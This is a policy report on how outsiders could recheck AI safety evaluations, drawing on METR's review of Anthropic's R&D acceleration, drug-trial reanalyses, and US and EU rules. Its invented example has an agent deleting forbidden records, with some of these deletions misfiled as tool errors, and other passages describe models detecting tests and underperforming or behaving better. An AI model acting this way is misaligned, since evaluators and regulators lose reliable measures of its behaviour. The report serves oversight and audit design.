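The deepest of these checks concerned whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received: measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff (about 15). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

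*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR reanalyzed the company's records and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore could not rerun the tests to check the scores.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and relies partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

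| Estimate of the speed-up | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Index for Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which can change the answer just as much.

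The estimated speed-up also depends on the earlier rate of progress. Suppose an index rises by 19 points a year now and rose by 10 points a year before, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the earlier scores understated progress and the true rate was 13.6 points a year, the speed-up is only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered such understatement a possible reason its estimate was lower with all developers included. Another possible reason was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

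Internal data strengthened the case for a speed-up. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and individual productivity is different from the rate at which the company's models improve.

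Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and the redactions arguably serve safety as well as profit if faster rivals make AI more dangerous, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

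METR disclosed several other weaknesses. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

This access also let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public wording is accurate for that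 figure, but a reader would not have guessed how close it was to two.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is crossed if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate and AI is responsible for a substantial part of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but describes it as plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. The review therefore criticises how Anthropic described its evidence more than it criticises the company's conclusions.

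METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the company had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 2 November it had also added an admission that it had recognised an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened.

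Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. As Zinner points out, forecasts for future models are among the material that METR saw but could not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot see the forecasts behind the company's public statement that it has met its threshold.

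## What would an outsider need in order to recheck an AI safety evaluation?

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to check a claim about the whole company's research. Rechecking a single safety evaluation should take much less time. The records that mattered in the drug disputes have close counterparts in AI testing, and each exposes a different kind of error.

| Drug trial record | AI counterpart | What its absence would hide |
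|---|---|---|
| Protocol, with dated amendments | Evaluation plan, dated before the first run | Whether the developer chose its measure, or its reasons for discarding runs, after seeing results |
| Case report forms | Transcripts | Unsafe acts that the grader missed or misfiled |
| Coding dictionary | Grading rules, including any instructions to a grading model | What each category of behaviour covers |
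| Register of all trials | List of all runs and model versions | Unfavourable runs and versions left out of the score |
| Clinical study report | Full internal report | Results and doubts missing from the public summary |

A useful plan states which model version the developer will test, on what tasks and how many times, what counts as unsafe, and when staff may discard a run. It also needs a date that outsiders can trust. The plan that might have settled the dispute over Study 329's added outcomes never surfaced. An AI developer could avoid such a dispute without revealing its plan early by publishing a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

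A dated plan proves less for an AI evaluation than for a drug trial. If a test takes only an afternoon, a developer can secretly run it before writing the plan, which a drug company cannot do with a trial. Only a full list of runs, including pilots, crashes and repeats, would reveal that the test came first. The list also has to identify model versions. Without them, Meta's 27 private entries to Chatbot Arena would look like one model with one score.

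Transcripts are better than case report forms in one respect, because software logs an AI agent's actions automatically. In Study 329, an event reached the form only if a teenager mentioned it and a psychiatrist wrote it down. But if a developer keeps an agent's final answers and deletes its commands, a reader can't tell whether the agent did something unsafe along the way.

Grading rules can greatly change a score even when every run is reported accurately. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra system card. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so in capability tests a refusal might mean that the model was unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refused 50 and failed at 20, it would score 80% under OpenAI's rule, 30% if refusals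 counted as failures, and 60% if they were excluded. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, and OpenAI disclosed it in the card. Martino Lena objects that the card doesn't identify the rule as a judgement call.

The internal report shows how the developer weighed its results. METR learned how close Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was to the policy threshold only because it had both versions of the August risk report.

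### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer gives an AI agent 1,000 office tasks and forbids it to delete certain records. The test software crashes in 40 runs, which the developer excludes as invalid. The agent deletes some of those records in 19 of the other 960 runs, so the system card reports unsafe behaviour in 2.0% of valid runs.

An outsider then reads the transcripts and finds that in 12 of the excluded runs, the agent had caused the crash by deleting forbidden records. In another 25 runs, all among the 960, the delete command removed the records and then returned an error message. The grader filed these 25 runs under "tool errors", which counts as safe.

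| Step | Unsafe runs | Runs counted | Rate | What exposes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 19 | 960 | 2.0% | |
| Put the 40 exclusions back, unread | 19 to 59 | 1,000 | 1.9% to 5.9% | List of all runs |
| Add the unsafe acts among the exclusions | 31 | 1,000 | 3.1% | Transcripts of the excluded runs |
| Add the unsafe acts filed as tool errors | 56 | 1,000 | 5.6% | Grading rules and transcripts |

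Even without transcripts, an outsider can see from the list of runs that 40 are missing from the score. If the developer graded the rest correctly, the true figure lies between 1.9% and 5.9%. The grading rules count a tool error as safe, so the outsider would also know to check the runs with tool errors.

An outsider would need the evaluation plan to interpret the numbers. If the developer had planned in advance to drop crashed runs, it followed its own rule, but the rule was a bad one. Unsafe acts were causing crashes, so 30% of the excluded runs were unsafe, compared with 4.6% of the others. Intention-to-treat analysis guards against the same problem in drug trials. If the developer wrote the rule after seeing the runs, readers would have reason to suspect that it wanted a lower unsafe rate.

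Ordinary statistics would not reveal the problem. The 95% confidence interval around the published figure runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, well below 5.6%, because it accounts only for chance, not for decisions about which runs to count. Repeating the test with the developer's software and grader would not reveal it either, because the new score would again be about 2%.

The outsider does not have to read all 1,000 transcripts. Suppose the developer labelled 60 of the valid runs as tool errors. Reading those 60 and the 40 excluded runs would uncover all 37 hidden unsafe runs. The outsider can then check a random sample of the 881 runs graded as safe. If a sample of 300 contains no unsafe runs, the unsafe rate among all 881 is unlikely to be above 1%.

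### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

While a model is available, an outsider who doubts a result can often rerun the test with a better grader and may never need the developer's records. This can be easier than repeating a drug trial, which can take years. Kapoor and Stroebl's agent runs, for example, cost less than $2 each.

Outsiders can no longer run a model once its developer retires it, and they never could if the model stayed inside the company. Access can also come too late to affect a release. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. When outsiders can't run the model, the developer's own transcripts are the best evidence available, so a developer that retires a model should keep its transcripts.

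New runs are also a poor check on rare behaviour. If an agent does something alarming once in every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't do it in another 1,000 runs. To find out what happened in the original incident, an outsider has to read its transcript.

Drug trials also have the advantage of comparing two groups. In the rosiglitazone trials, the number of heart attacks varied widely depending on who counted them, but the odds ratios changed much less. Many AI safety evaluations report a single rate with no control group, so every missed event lowers the result. In the invented example, the exclusions and misfiled runs cut the rate by almost two-thirds.

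Testing an older model in the same way would help. Suppose the older model's published figure was 38 unsafe runs out of 960 and its true figure was 112 out of 1,000. The new model would then be unsafe about half as often as the older one by both the published and the corrected figures. This comparison is reliable only if the grader misses the same share of both models' unsafe acts, but a more capable model may well fail in ways that the grader's designers did not foresee.

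A model can also detect that it is being tested and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a drug still causes side effects in patients who know they are in a trial. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), includes a related problem in its definition of deception, where a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. If a model behaves differently in tests, a perfect recount of the transcripts would accurately measure its behaviour there but might be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

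Transcripts offer a partial check if they include the model's reasoning. Suppose that in 400 of the 1,000 invented runs the agent remarks that the task looks like a test, and that four of those runs (1.0%) are unsafe, compared with 52 of the other 600 (8.7%). The higher rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use, although the tasks that look like tests may differ in other ways. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The GPT-6 Astra system card also reports that monitoring the model's reasoning has become harder and less reliable, as Martino Lena points out.

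The sensitive material also differs between drug trials and AI evaluations. Trial files contain private medical details, and a company can often remove the ones that identify patients without affecting the analysis. The Study 329 reanalysts didn't need patients' names. In an AI transcript, the dangerous part may be what the outsider has to grade. If a test asks whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a reader who can't see the instructions the model gave can't judge whether they would work. Some of these dangers are temporary, since a transcript that reveals a software flaw is much safer to publish once engineers have fixed it. Publication also reveals the test's tasks, which may then end up in later models' training data.

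### How outsiders could get access

Public release allows the most checking, because people who disagree with the first reanalysis can work from the same records. Hanula's team could recount hospital admissions among people taking Tamiflu because the study reports were public. Developers could publish nearly all their evaluation plans, grading rules and lists of runs, as well as transcripts of tests with no dangerous content. They could not responsibly publish transcripts of successful work on weapons or unpatched security flaws.

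Secure remote access lets outsiders read sensitive records while the files stay on the developer's computers. The "periscope" through which Le Noury's team read GSK's forms shows how poor design can keep such access from being useful. A usable system would let several people grade the same transcripts separately, search and annotate them, run their own software, and export their grades. Large collections also require an AI model to do the first search, preferably one from a company other than the developer.

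A vetted reviewer can read material that nobody should publish, and then tell the public what it shows. This helps the public only if the reviewer is free to disagree with the developer in print. Anthropic could have vetoed the METR review, which was a weakness. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a better rule for independent evaluators who test models already on sale. Developers may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the findings would materially increase the risk. That exception is reasonable, but a developer could apply it too broadly. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

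Random sampling takes less work and limits how much sensitive material leaves the company. Signatories of the EU code agree to give the European Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a sufficiently large number if the office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a run looks like but far too few to check a rate. If the invented developer drew five of its 960 valid runs, it would have about a 12% chance of including at least one of the 25 misfiled ones. It would need to draw about 110 runs to have a 95% chance.

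The choice of which runs to sample from also matters, because a sample of the 960 valid runs can't include the 12 unsafe acts among the exclusions. A sample of 77 transcripts from all 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 37 hidden cases. A sample of 200 would typically contain about 11 unsafe runs, giving an interval of roughly 3% to 10%, which excludes the published 2.0%. The outsider should choose the runs, and the developer should have to finalize the full list before learning which ones were chosen.

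For most evaluations, a mix of public release and restricted review would probably work best. The developer could publish the plan, the grading rules and a list of runs with their labels. An outsider could then read the transcripts of every excluded run and a random sample of the rest. A vetted reviewer could read any transcripts too dangerous to release. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer about those transcripts, but they could see how many there were and how the developer had graded them.

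### Cost, secrecy and hostile analysts

Developers can fairly object that preparing records for outsiders takes staff time away from safety research. The work should still be much lighter than it was for Study 329, because transcripts are searchable files that the developer already has. At 15 minutes each, an outsider could read the 100 suspicious transcripts in the invented example and 300 of the others in 100 hours. Agent runs that last for days would take longer, and AI readers could shorten the work only if people checked a share of their judgements. A developer could also prepare records only for the few evaluations it relies on when deciding to release a model.

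Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection here than it was for Tamiflu. A transcript can contain a model's full reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model, and an internal report may describe training methods. This is a good reason to limit who reads those documents, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of excluded runs or the definition of a tool error, which would be of little use to a rival.

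A hostile analyst could call every ambiguous transcript unsafe. The safeguards from the drug disputes also apply here, namely a published analysis plan, graders who don't know how the developer scored each run, and access for other people to the disputed cases. Suppose the invented developer contests 10 of the 25 runs filed as tool errors. If the analyst concedes all ten, 46 of the 1,000 runs still count as unsafe, or 4.6%, which is more than twice the published rate. The developer's graders may also have a stake, since their employer would usually prefer the lower number.

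### What the law puts in official hands

The US state laws give officials summaries, while the EU code gives them some of the underlying records.

| Law or code | What officials receive | What the public receives | Who could reanalyse an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | The developer's safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, with redactions | Nobody outside the company |
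| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same, plus the redacted audit report | Possibly the auditor |
| EU code of practice | The full report on each model, with sample transcripts | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The AI Office in part, and outside evaluators |

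California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. The summaries are due every three months by default. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rule, but the summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

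Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests, which worked well in the Tamiflu case. Even a successful request would not be much help, because a summary doesn't include the individual runs an outsider would need to recount. Developers must explain redactions in the documents they publish and keep the redacted information for five years, but those documents would not normally include transcripts.

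The two states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception might protect a developer that sincerely believed a figure like the hypothetical 2.0%, even if the true rate was nearly three times as high.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

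The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which could make a recount of 1,000 transcripts very slow. The audit is also narrower than a reanalysis, because it checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, including its own published safety framework. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test it had promised without checking whether the 2.0% result was correct.

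The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it and send the same version to the state. The Illinois General Assembly has also exempted any of the auditor's working papers that reach state officials from freedom of information requests.

The EU arrangement comes closest to what drug regulators have. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, the AI Office receives a report on each model that poses what the EU calls systemic risk. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though the office can allow a short delay. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how the developer scored them, and random samples from the evaluations. With a larger sample, the office could do a modest reanalysis of its own.

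Under the code, developers should also have qualified outsiders evaluate most of these models. They should give these evaluators suitable access to the model, test sets and past results, and usually at least 20 business days. The evaluators could therefore recheck some of the company's own evaluations, though they must agree to protect confidential information. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified.

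The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the act, which is binding, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

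These powers are most useful to an official who knows what to ask for. Martino Lena argues that the code leaves developers too much freedom to decide which of their choices need explaining. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgement calls developers have to make, and that each developer state its choice on each. If the list covered excluded runs and the treatment of errors, the hypothetical developer would have had to disclose both before anyone asked for a transcript.
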